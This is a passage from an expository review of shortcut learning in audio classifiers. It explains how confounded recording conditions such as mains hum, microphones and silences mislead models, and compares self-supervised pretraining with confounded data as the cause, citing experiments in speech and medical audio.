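# Shortcut learning in audio classifiers under domain shift and noise

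## Shortcuts, domain shift and noise in audio classification

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a label to a sound recording, such as the species of a calling bird, the presence of a disease in a patient's voice, or whether a person or a machine produced a stretch of speech. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on recordings that people have already labelled. Shortcut learning is a common failure in this training, in which the network bases its decisions on something that merely accompanies the label in the training recordings, such as the electrical hum of one hospital's examination room. Its accuracy then falls on recordings where that sound or other cue is missing or different.

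Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof, and in 1904 an expert commission found no trickery. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching the questioner, whose posture and face changed slightly as the taps reached the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, so his high score measured his ability to read these cues rather than to do arithmetic.

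### From recording to label

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements taken at a microphone thousands of times a second. Most classifiers first turn it into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Software cuts the recording into short windows, computes how much energy each window holds at each frequency, and usually takes the logarithm. The encoder, by far the largest part of most networks, then turns the spectrogram into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the clip. A classifier head turns the embedding into one score per label, and a final step rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

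Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, built a fairly typical audio classifier. They froze a pretrained encoder, averaged its output over time and trained a small head to distinguish five classes of sound. This is called linear probing when the head is a single linear layer. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder further on the labels. Encoders are often pretrained by self-supervised learning on unlabelled audio, with training targets made from the audio itself.

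Training on labels means adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the cross-entropy, also called log-loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ recordings, $y_i$ is its label, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, split the expected cost per example into two parts:

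$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,H(p^*_x) + D_{KL}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\,\big]$$

The entropy $H(p^*_x)$ is the uncertainty about the label that no classifier can remove. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the network's probabilities $p_x$ are from the true ones $p^*_x$, and is zero when they match. Training therefore pushes the network towards the label probabilities of the training collection given the whole recording, and neither term distinguishes a bird's call from the wind behind it.

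### What one recording contains

In a photograph a cow hides the grass behind it. Sounds do not hide each other in this way; they add up. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, use this property to build test clips with chosen backgrounds, according to the formula

$$x_{mix}(t) = x_{fg}(t) + \alpha\,10^{(L_{fg}-L_{bg}-\gamma)/20}\,x_{bg}(t)$$

where $x_{fg}$ is the foreground sound, $x_{bg}$ the background, $L_{fg}$ and $L_{bg}$ their loudness in decibels, $\alpha$ a mixing coefficient and $\gamma$ the margin by which the background should be quieter. They set $\gamma$ to 8 dB because measurements of everyday settings put most signal-to-noise ratios between about 2 and 14 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the level of the wanted sound relative to the noise: 0 dB means equal power, 10 dB ten times as much, 20 dB a hundred times. At 8 dB the foreground has about six times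 the power of the background, so an ordinary recording holds plenty of background for a classifier to use.

The room and the microphone leave their marks differently. Each acts as a filter, which strengthens some frequencies, weakens others and, in the case of a room, smears the sound out in time. A simple model of the whole recording is

$$x = h_{mic} * (h_{room} * s + b)$$

with $s$ the source, $b$ the background, $h$ the response of the room or microphone to a single click, and $*$ the operation of filtering, known as convolution. In a logarithmic spectrogram the microphone's filter becomes, to a good approximation, the same fixed pattern added to every window from the first to the last. Averaging over time, as many classifiers do, leaves that pattern intact.

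Forensic work that tries to identify recording devices shows how much these marks reveal. In *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) played the same sounds to 20 smartphones in an echo-free room and trained a classifier to name the phone. On clean speech from speakers absent from the training data, it was right almost 100% of the time at a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz and up to 92% at 16 kHz. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Some phones are easy to identify. Two of the models remove everything above 8 kHz, and another appears to replace the gaps between words with digital silence. The echo-free room made the task cleaner than it would be with everyday recordings, but it also rules out differences in surroundings as the explanation.

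Mains electricity also leaves a trace in recordings, a hum at a nominal 50 or 60 Hz that drifts slightly as demand on the grid changes. *InterGridNet* (Korgialas, Tsingalis and colleagues, 2025) used this drift to identify which of nine power grids a recording came from, with 92% accuracy. Over half of the test recordings came straight from the mains through a special circuit. Accuracy was 80% on microphone recordings alone, in a smaller validation set. Those recordings were made near large electrical devices, so a faint hum in a field recording would identify the grid less reliably.

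Music genre classifiers can rely on information that people cannot hear. In 2016 Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, examined systems that sorted a well-known collection of music clips into ten genres. A simple classifier got 60.4% right using only content below 20 Hz, which is inaudible. The researchers then filtered that content out of the test clips. This was an intervention, a deliberate change to one property of a recording to test whether the classifier's decision depends on it. One system's score fell from 79.2% to 31.6%, though the researchers could hear no difference in the clips. The filter itself may have caused some of that fall, since it produced feature values absent from the training data. The 60.4% result is stronger evidence. It fell to 22.5% when the researchers removed faulty and duplicate clips and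 kept each artist's songs entirely in either the training or the test data, so much of the inaudible information probably identified particular recordings or artists. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) reviews older evidence that genre scores are inflated when the training and test data share artists or albums.

Encoders don't preserve all traces of a recording equally well. *Probing Spatial Structure in Pretrained Audio Representations* (2026) notes that a waveform implicitly contains the room's response, but finds that pretrained encoders preserve facts about the source much better than the room's size, shape or reverberation. This is somewhat reassuring, though recognising that two clips share a room may require less information than estimating its volume. Microphones and editing are a separate issue. *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings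 to Common Effects* (2025) points to earlier work on how embeddings respond to the microphone channel, and to the diverse recording conditions within large audio datasets.

The cues that turn up most often in the literature on shortcuts are these:

- silence: pauses at the start or end of a clip that last longer in one class
- hum: interference from the wiring of one recording site
- loudness: a level, or a range between quiet and loud, that differs by class
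- codec: artefacts of the compression that one class went through
- co-occurring sounds: laughter around applause, wind around birdsong
- interviewer: a second voice that speaks differently to patients and to healthy volunteers

Detectors of fake speech can use silence, codec artefacts and loudness as shortcuts. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) summarises work by Müller and colleagues, who found that genuine clips in a standard collection have longer silences at both ends than fake ones, and that the length of the opening silence alone predicts the label well above chance. According to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), detectors can learn to treat codec artefacts as a sign of fakery if the fakes in their training data have passed through a neural codec, a network that compresses and rebuilds sound. They may then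 flag compressed genuine speech as fake. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), raising the background noise and flattening the peaks of genuine speech made detectors more likely to flag it as fake.

### Shortcut, spurious correlation, confounder, domain shift

The task cue is the part of the sound that the label is meant to describe, such as a bird's call or a patient's voice. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts it with a "bias cue", such as the background behind an object in a photograph. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and the label that comes from how the data were collected. The cause is often a confounder, a factor linked to both the label and the sound. For example, if one hospital recorded most of the patients and its rooms hum, the hospital is the confounder. A shortcut is a cue other than the task cue that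 predicts the label in one dataset and that the model has learned to use.

Researchers often use these terms more loosely than this. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, observe that researchers apply all three to the same problem. They also count some real-world correlations as spurious, such as the one between waterbirds and water when the task is to recognise the bird. In their account, the step from correlation to shortcut matters most, because a correlation in the data does no harm until a model relies on it.

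Domain shift is any difference in distribution between the training recordings and the recordings a classifier receives in use. An in-distribution test uses held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses data with different conditions or correlations. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well in-distribution but fails out-of-distribution. In-distribution testing alone cannot distinguish such a rule from the intended one.

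A classifier's accuracy can drop on new data even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, because the new recordings may be harder. Birds may be further away, traffic may mask the call, a phone may cut off the frequencies that carry it, or patients may speak another dialect. A classifier that used only the task cue would lose accuracy in all of these cases.

Bolaños and colleagues trained two classifiers for each of five target sounds, one on clips where a second sound always accompanied the target and one on clips without the second sound, then tested both classifiers on both kinds of clip. They measured recall, the share of a class that the classifier finds, averaged over target and non-target clips. For running liquid, with a woman's speech as the second sound, the classifier trained with speech fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the speech was absent. The classifier trained without speech scored 0.83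 on both sets, so the clips without speech were no harder, which suggests that the first classifier used the speech as a shortcut.

The evidence for a shortcut is less clear for birdsong with wind. The classifier trained with wind dropped by 0.18 on windless clips, but the one trained without wind also dropped by 0.08, so part of the first drop may have nothing to do with shortcuts. A classifier trained on applause without laughter fell from 0.90 to 0.80 when laughter was present, even though its training data contained no shortcut. The researchers found no sign of a shortcut for dogs with a clock in the background, although that training data did contain one. With about 50 test clips per class, the smaller differences are uncertain. A causal diagram later in the report describes the difference between shortcuts and other causes of a drop in general terms.

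### A worked example: the humming room

Suppose a clinic wants to detect a disease from the voice, and half of its recordings come from patients and half from healthy people. The task cue, say roughness in the voice, gives the right answer 80% of the time. Most patients were recorded in a room with mains hum and most healthy volunteers in a quiet one, so hum predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. Given the label, the two cues are independent.

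Write $t = +1$ if the voice points to disease and $t = -1$ if it points to health, and define $h$ in the same way for the hum. Because the labels are balanced and the cues are independent given the label, the evidence from each cue simply adds up on the scale of log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{patient}\mid t,h)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid t,h)} = t\,\log\frac{0.80}{0.20} + h\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 1.39\,t + 2.94\,h$$

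The classifier is about 99% confident when the cues agree. They disagree in 23% of recordings, and in those the hum outweighs the voice by 2.94 to 1.39. The best possible classifier for these data therefore always gives the answer that the hum indicates, and the voice affects only its confidence.

| Test recordings | Best classifier for the training data | Task cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same collection | 95% | 80% |
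| Hum unrelated to the label | 50% | 80% |
| Link between hum and label reversed | 5% | 80% |

A perfect fit to confounded data is enough to produce a shortcut, and no step of the training malfunctioned here. The classifier has not memorised individual recordings, and its 95% on held-out data is correct for that collection. Its average cross-entropy is 0.16, against 0.50 for a classifier that uses the voice alone, so training would push a network away from the behaviour the clinic wants. More recordings from the same two rooms would not help, since they would only make the estimate of 2.94 more precise. The hum stops outweighing the voice only when it agrees with the label less than 80% of the time, which would require the clinic to record more than a fifth of each group in the other group's room.

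Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar real case with chest X-rays. A pneumonia detector had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and made reasonable predictions using each hospital's rate of pneumonia. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

Accuracy is the simplest measure of a classifier, but two others are common when the output is a score and someone must choose a threshold. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value far below 0.5 means that the classifier usually ranks negatives above positives, and the humming-room classifier would get 0.08 with the link reversed. The equal error rate (EER), the usual measure for fake-speech detectors, is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm and miss rates are equal. Lower is better and 50%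 is chance. The tester finds that threshold separately for each test set, so the EER can hide a shift in the scores. If a change of microphone pushed every score towards "fake" by the same amount, the EER would not change, but a detector with a fixed threshold would label more genuine speech as fake. For that reason, *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* also reports both kinds of error at a threshold fixed in advance.

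### Why networks may prefer simple cues

In the humming room, the shortcut was a better predictor than the task cue. Networks also learn shortcuts that are less predictive than the task cue, and a good fit to the data cannot explain why.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, demonstrated shortcut learning with artificial data. One input always gave the right label. A second, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 further inputs were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the second input agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A rule based on the first input would have made no mistakes. Among the many solutions that fit the training data, this kind of training tends towards the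 one with the smallest weights that still separates the classes by a fixed margin, and a large input needs only a small weight. The model therefore relies on the second input and uses the noise to fit the exceptions, roughly one example in ten.

The experiment contained no audio, but by analogy a similar imbalance might occur in sound, since a steady hum fills every window of a clip while a bird may call for half a second.

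Other work attributes the preference to simplicity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that when several features were equally predictive, networks relied on the simplest one and ignored the rest. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) proposed that this happens because far more of a network's possible parameter settings correspond to simple rules than to complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule.

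Marty and colleagues add the amount of data to this picture. They treat learning as compression, in which the network settles on the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $N$ is the number of training examples. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude shortcut wins. As $N$ grows, a complex but more accurate rule starts to pay for itself. If the task cue is the more accurate one, more data cures the shortcut. If subtle traces of the recording site would improve the predictions further, more data eventually brings those in as well, and the network becomes less reliable at new sites. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, so whether audio networks switch at comparable points is an open question.

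There are three main views on what to change. The first is that the problem comes from training on labels alone, so the encoder should first learn the structure of sound from unlabelled audio. The second is that the problem comes from confounded datasets, because as long as hum and diagnosis are correlated in the recordings, a model trained by any method can end up relying on the hum. The third is that training on labels is a valid approach and only needs better supervision, with broader and more varied labelled data.

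## The case for self-supervision against label-only training

A label holds very little information about a recording. The clinic's label, patient or healthy, is one bit, while ten seconds of 16-bit audio at 16 kHz take up more than two million bits. Training on labels rewards a network for using any cue that separates the classes, and once one cue separates most of the recordings, a second improves the loss only slightly. In the humming room, adding the voice to the hum lowers the average cross-entropy by only 0.04, about a fifth of the reduction from the voice alone. If the hum matched the diagnosis perfectly, adding the voice would not lower the cross-entropy at all.

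Self-supervised pretraining requires an encoder to predict a hidden stretch of sound, or to recognise that two excerpts belong together. A steady hum does not help predict the next vowel, so an encoder that predicts it well must represent the voice. Its embedding should then contain the task cue as well as the easy one, and a small head trained later can use either. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) makes a strong version of this argument, saying that labels leave out much of the information in the signal, whereas a self-supervised task forces the model to represent the entire input. *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) applies the argument to shortcuts, arguing that when two cues predict the label equally well, supervised training does not push the network to learn both.

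The entire input includes the hum, though. How much of it an encoder keeps depends on the training objective.

### Contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, the encoder is trained to pick the right match for a piece of audio from a set of candidates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the usual loss, InfoNCE. Its network turns each 10 ms of speech into a vector $z_t$ and summarises everything up to time $t$ in a context vector $c_t$. The network is trained to use $c_t$ to recognise the true vector $k$ steps ahead among $N$ candidates. The other $N-1$, called negatives, come from elsewhere in the data.

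$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp(z_{t+k}^{\top}W_k\,c_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(z_j^{\top}W_k\,c_t)}\right]$$

Each distance $k$ has its own learned matrix $W_k$. The loss is again cross-entropy, with the position of the true candidate as the label. The exponentiated score that minimises this loss is proportional to $p(x_{t+k}\mid c_t)/p(x_{t+k})$, which measures how much more likely the true continuation is given the context than in general. A feature therefore helps if the context and the continuation share it and the negatives mostly lack it.

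Noise that changes from one window to the next doesn't help predict the sound a tenth of a second later, so the loss discourages the encoder from keeping it. The effects of a hum, a room or a microphone last for the whole recording, so they help distinguish the true continuation from negatives taken from other recordings, but not from negatives taken from the same one. The choice of negatives therefore matters. van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on 100 hours of audiobooks, then used a linear head to identify which of 41 speech sounds was present. Accuracy was 65.2% when all the negatives came from the same sequence and 57.3% when they came only from other sequences by a mix of speakers. Using only other sequences by the same speaker gave 64.6%, so most of the difference seems to come from the speaker's voice, or from something that goes with it, such as the speaker's microphone.

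The same experiments offer some evidence that one embedding can hold several kinds of information. With the default mix of negatives, linear heads identified the speech sound with 64.6% accuracy and the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4% accuracy. Networks of the same design trained on the labels reached 74.6% and 98.5%.

Many later systems compare whole excerpts. They treat two excerpts of one clip, each altered at random, as a positive pair and excerpts of other clips as negatives. Because all the negatives come from other recordings, the loss does not train the encoder to ignore the microphone or the room.

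### Masked prediction

In masked prediction, the encoder has to fill in hidden parts of a recording from the rest. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) combines this with a contrastive loss. A first network turns the waveform into one vector every 20 ms. Training hides about half of these vectors, in spans that average 299 ms. A transformer, which can relate any moment of the recording to any other, uses the remaining vectors to pick the true vector at each hidden step from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong candidates come from other hidden steps of the same utterance, so they share its microphone and room, and the transformer cannot use either to identify the true vector.

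wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking the true vector for a hidden time step from a set of candidates, and background sound that changes during the utterance can still help it do so. As a partial safeguard, it quantises the candidates by replacing each with a combination of entries from two learned lists of 320, which allows at most 102,400 possibilities. Baevski and colleagues also trained a version with unquantised candidates. It picked the true vector 78% of the time instead of 62%, but after fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed speech its word error rate was higher, at 8.58% against 7.97%. They attribute this to details of the speaker and background in the unquantised targets, which make the task easier and the resulting encoder less useful. If so, this is a shortcut inside a self-supervised objective. Similarly, hiding single steps instead of longer spans made the task trivial and speech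 recognition worse.

HuBERT does without the wrong candidates. A clustering algorithm first sorts short frames of speech into 100 groups according to the shape of their spectrum and how it is changing. The network then predicts the group of each hidden frame:

$$L_m = -\sum_{t\in M}\log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t)$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden frames, $z_t$ the group of frame $t$, and $\tilde{X}$ the recording with those frames hidden. After this first round, Hsu and colleagues cluster the network's embeddings into 500 groups and train again with these groups as the targets. They stress that it matters more for the groups to be consistent than correct.

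Training does not reward the network for encoding variation that has no effect on the cluster assignments. The microphone may have an effect, because the pattern it adds to every frame could move some frames into different clusters. The network would then predict better if it encoded the microphone.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *BEATs*, extended the idea from speech to sound in general. Their encoder works on a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands cut into patches of 16 by 16, as *OpenBEATs* (2025) describes it. Training hides 75% of the patches and has the encoder predict a discrete label for each hidden one. In the first round the label of patch $x_t$ is

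$$\hat{z}_t = \arg\min_i \lVert v_i - W x_t \rVert^2$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vectors $v_i$ are random and stay fixed. The trained encoder then serves as a teacher for a tokenizer, a second network that assigns better labels, and the next encoder trains on those. *OpenBEATs* gives up to three rounds.

Chen and colleagues argue that an encoder trained to predict labels can discard redundant detail that one trained to reconstruct the spectrogram has to keep. Their model, BEATs, outperformed the best earlier single model on AudioSet, which has about two million labelled clips, with a mean average precision of 48.6% against 47.4%. But this was an in-distribution test after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the discarded detail includes recording conditions. A constant hum is audible in the visible quarter of the patches, and the encoder can easily infer it in the hidden ones if their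 labels depend on it. Chen and colleagues also allow the teacher to be an encoder fine-tuned on human labels, so shortcuts from those labels could enter the targets.

### Learning to ignore chosen changes

BYOL-A, by Niizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL for Audio*, uses neither hidden patches nor negatives. It makes two altered versions of each clip and trains one network to predict another network's output for the other version. The loss is

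$$L = 2 - 2\,\frac{\langle q, z'\rangle}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert}$$

where $q$ is the first network's prediction and $z'$ the second network's output. It is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. A constant output would also achieve this, so the design needs some protection against it. Only the first network learns from the loss, and the second follows it as a slowly moving average. In practice this arrangement, together with the extra prediction step, prevents the collapse.

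The alterations determine what the encoder learns to ignore. BYOL-A mixes in one of the last 2,048 clips at low volume, crops and resizes the spectrogram to imitate changes in pitch and timing, and fades the volume. The encoder should therefore become less sensitive to faint background sounds, pitch, timing and loudness. It isn't trained to ignore room echo, microphone frequency response, codec artefacts or hum, because both versions inherit these from the original clip, although the mixed-in sound may partly cover the hum.

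Choosing the alterations takes knowledge of the task, and a poor choice can do harm. If a change in vocal pitch were a symptom of the disease, an encoder that ignored pitch would lose part of the information it needed for the task. Niizumi and colleagues point out a similar conflict in human listening, where people ignore the speaker to recognise words and the words to recognise a speaker.

### Evidence from unfamiliar domains

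Research on speech recognition provided early evidence that pretraining helps when domains differ. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) separately varied the unlabelled audio for pretraining, the ten hours of transcribed speech for fine-tuning, and the test recordings. All three came from audiobooks, TED talks and telephone calls. The table gives some of the word error rates.

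| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Pretrained on fine-tuning domain only | Test domain added to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | TED talks | 12.9% | 8.9% |
| TED talks | Audiobooks | 23.4% | 12.8% |
| Audiobooks | Telephone calls | 36.5% | 16.1% |
| TED talks | Telephone calls | 35.7% | 16.2% |

The improvement depended on the kind of pretraining audio, not just the amount. With pretraining fixed at 450 hours and fine-tuning on TED talks, the error rate on audiobooks was 23.1% when all the pretraining audio came from TED talks and 14.5% when half came from audiobooks. Variety also helped with domains absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning. On Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences from Wikipedia, a model fine-tuned on audiobooks had an error rate of 31.5% after pretraining on audiobooks alone and 27.1% after pretraining on all three sources.

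In a larger experiment, unlabelled audio from the test domain closed 66% to 73% of the gap between models trained on labels from the wrong domain and models trained on labels from the right one. One of these larger models had transcripts only for audiobooks and saw no TED talks in pretraining or fine-tuning. Its error rate on TED talks was 5.4%, against 9.4% for an earlier model trained on audiobook labels alone. Another earlier model, which had no pretraining but used labels from five collections, including TED talks, reached 5.7%. Broad labelled data came close to the same result, which is consistent with the view that better supervision is enough.

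These experiments provide better evidence about domain shift than about shortcuts. A transcript contains far more information than a diagnosis, and background hum cannot predict the words in a sentence, so a network trained on transcripts has less opportunity to rely on the recording conditions. Hsu, Sriram and colleagues also did not introduce a misleading cue. Their results are a good reason to collect unlabelled audio from the places where a system will be used, but they do not show whether pretraining would stop a classifier from relying on a cue that predicts its label.

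More recently, Ogg (2025), in *Self-Supervised Convolutional Audio Models are Flexible Acoustic Feature Learners*, tested how well embeddings transfer between kinds of sound by training three BYOL-A encoders: one on about 5,000 hours of speech, one on a similar amount of other sound, and one on both. Ogg then trained linear heads on the frozen encoders to recognise everyday sounds, musical instruments, spoken commands and speakers, and to detect speech in films. The content of the pretraining data made only a small difference to performance, even on tasks outside the pretraining domain.

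Ogg ran the same tests on two public models. Yamnet, trained on labelled sounds, and WavLM, pretrained by self-supervision on speech, both excelled in their own domain and tended to do poorly outside it. WavLM's result shows that labels cannot be the only cause of this narrowness. Yamnet was also the only model to do well on ESC-50, a small collection of environmental sounds. Each head was trained and tested on a single collection, so a shortcut could have raised any of these scores. Ogg also found that distances between BYOL-A embeddings followed differences in the energy of particular frequency bands, and a change of microphone alters that energy too.

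### Two excerpts share a microphone

The most direct objection to contrastive learning is that an encoder can match two excerpts of a clip by recognising the recording they come from. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that the InfoNCE loss does not rule this out. They proved that, for idealised data with independent features and unlimited negatives, an encoder that represents any given feature and another that omits it can both reach the lowest possible loss. Reaching that loss therefore does not guarantee that the encoder has kept the cue the classifier needs.

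They also trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower loss tended to be better at colour, the easy feature, and worse at shape and texture. Using negatives that were harder to tell from the positive improved shape and texture but worsened colour. A related proof explains this by showing that the best encoder discards any feature shared by the positive and all the negatives. Drawing audio negatives from the same recording applies the same principle, because every candidate then shares the same microphone.

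For cases where the easy feature should be kept, Robinson and colleagues proposed perturbing the embeddings during training to remove whatever the encoder currently uses to tell positives from negatives, so that the encoder has to learn other features as well. This reduced feature suppression and improved results on photographs and medical images. In the clinic, it might help the encoder learn a neglected voice cue, but nothing in the method would make it discard the hum.

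In audio, speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, shows how large the problem can be. *Self-Supervised Training of Speaker Encoder with Multi-Modal Diverse Positive Pairs* (2022) warned that an encoder trained on pairs from a single utterance may also learn the acoustic environment and the recording channel. Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling*, measured the effect on a collection of 5,994 speakers in 145,569 YouTube videos. With both excerpts from one utterance, a standard contrastive method had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.00%, which fell to 6.30% when training included added noise and simulated reverberation. Using the speaker labels to take the second excerpt from a different recording of the same person cut the EER from 6.30% to 1.72%.

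Lepage and Dehak then found a way to choose better pairs without labels. They observed that after ordinary training, excerpts from one recording lie closest together, and other recordings of the same speaker lie nearby. They divided the embeddings into 25,000 clusters, about four times the number of speakers, and took the second excerpt from a neighbouring cluster, so that it often came from a different recording of the same speaker. This lowered the EER to 2.57%, or 2.77% without noise and reverberation. A fully supervised network still did better, at 1.34%.

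This is a strong reply for speaker verification, though some of the channel remains in the embedding. The ratio of speaker information to recording information in the embeddings was 1.01 at first, and the new pairs raised it only to 1.09. The method also benefits from having about 24 videos per speaker. A clinic that records each person once, with most patients in the humming room, has no second recording to pair with the first. A patient's nearest neighbours in the embedding might well be other people recorded in the same room.

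Other methods change the excerpts. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning of Sound Event Representations* (2020) mixes a different background into each excerpt so that the pair has less in common. *Self-Supervised Learning from Automatically Separated Sound Scenes* (2021) uses software to split a clip into its component sounds and pairs the full mixture with one of them, which encourages the encoder to ignore sounds that happen to occur together. Both approaches suit backgrounds that are added to the wanted sound, such as wind behind birdsong. They help less with the effect of the microphone, which filters every component of the recording.

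### A good embedding with a confounded head

Even if pretraining succeeds and the embedding contains both the voice and the hum, the clinic still has to train a head on its labels. If a linear head can use both cues, minimising the cross-entropy gives the same weights as before, and the hum still has more weight than the voice. The classifier then depends on the hum as much as one trained on labels from the start.

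Shi and colleagues demonstrated this with images, in a design that separates the encoder from the head. They compared one supervised network with three self-supervised methods and four kinds of autoencoder, which learn by reconstructing their input. One dataset joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with an aeroplane, so the digit alone was enough to classify the image. In another dataset, each of three shapes had its own colour. They trained the encoders on these confounded images, froze them, and trained two linear heads on each, one on the confounded images and one on images that paired the two cues at random. They then tested both heads on randomly paired images.

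| Harder cue to recognise | Encoder | Head trained on confounded images | Head trained on random pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (chance 50%) | Self-supervised | 51% | 86% |
| | Autoencoder | 51% | 80% |
| | Supervised | 51% | 52% |
| Shape (chance 33%) | Self-supervised | 33% | 83% |
| | Autoencoder | 33% | 53% |
| | Supervised | 33% | 44% |

The last column supports the argument for self-supervision. The supervised encoder lost nearly all linearly readable information about the photograph, while the self-supervised encoders kept most of it. The second-to-last column supports the objection. Every method was at chance when its head was trained on the confounded images, so the heads did not use the harder cue even when self-supervision had made it available.

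Defenders of self-supervision can reply that a head is much easier to correct than an encoder. The head has few parameters, so a small set of recordings without the confounding may be enough to retrain it. If the encoder has discarded a cue, however, retraining the head cannot recover it.

The advantage of self-supervision depends on the strength of the correlation. The supervised encoders in the table were trained with a perfect correlation, so learning the harder cue had no benefit during training. When Shi and colleagues weakened the correlation between colour and shape to 0.5, the supervised encoder did as well as the self-supervised ones. Results on realistic images were also mixed, even with heads retrained on a tenth of the data from the new domain. On tissue scans from an unfamiliar hospital, the self-supervised encoders averaged 89.8% and the supervised one 86.8%. On satellite images,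 the supervised encoder did better, with 35.6% against 29.6% in the worst-performing region. When the researchers selected the tissue scans so that the hospital predicted the diagnosis perfectly, the self-supervised average fell to 80.9% and the supervised score to 73.4%, although the supervised score varied by about six points between runs.

None of these experiments used sound, so an audio encoder might keep more or less of the harder cue. Either way, the head would still need a different set of training examples.

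## The case that confounded datasets are to blame, from medical recordings

On the second view, the data matter much more than the encoder and its pretraining. If diagnosis and recording conditions are correlated in a dataset, any sufficiently capable model will use the correlation. The solution is then to collect recordings differently, match the groups being compared, and test for any remaining correlation.

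The humming-room calculation generalises. Let $y$ be the diagnosis, $v$ the voice and $c$ the recording conditions. If the voice and the conditions are again independent given the diagnosis, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid v,c)}{P(y=0\mid v,c)} = \log\frac{P(v\mid y=1,c)}{P(v\mid y=0,c)} + \log\frac{P(c\mid y=1)}{P(c\mid y=0)} + \log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}$$

Cross-entropy training pushes every network, pretrained or not, towards the left side of the equation. The second term on the right is the contribution of the recording conditions. It is zero only if the clinic recorded patients and healthy volunteers under the same mix of conditions, and changing the architecture or pretraining does not affect it. A more capable network comes closer to the left side, so it should use this term more fully than a weaker one.

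Medical collections are prone to such links because most of them compare patients with a separately recruited group of healthy people. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) studies chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease common in smokers. It calls differences between the people in the two groups, such as age and smoking history, the dominant threat in studies of this kind. Age is audible in a voice on any microphone, so $c$ has to cover who the speakers are as well as where they were recorded. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 27 clinical speech tasks, reports that models trained on small collections consistently fail on new data, and that researchers largely blame confounding by recording conditions, equipment and demographics.

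### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of speech for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. In its recordings, people with and without the disease describe a drawing called "Cookie Theft" to an interviewer. One group reported 94.2% accuracy on the original recordings. Two competitions, ADReSS and ADReSSo, used recordings from the same corpus after removing noise and evening out the volume. Audio-only systems in those competitions mostly scored between 73% and 79%.

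Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked into this gap in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. They used the transcripts' timestamps to split each Pitt recording into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence, and joined the silent stretches end to end. They then fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on each kind of audio, using one recording per person, and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is used once as the test set. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on the competition data and on a Mandarin collection from a Shanghai hospital in which people described the same picture.

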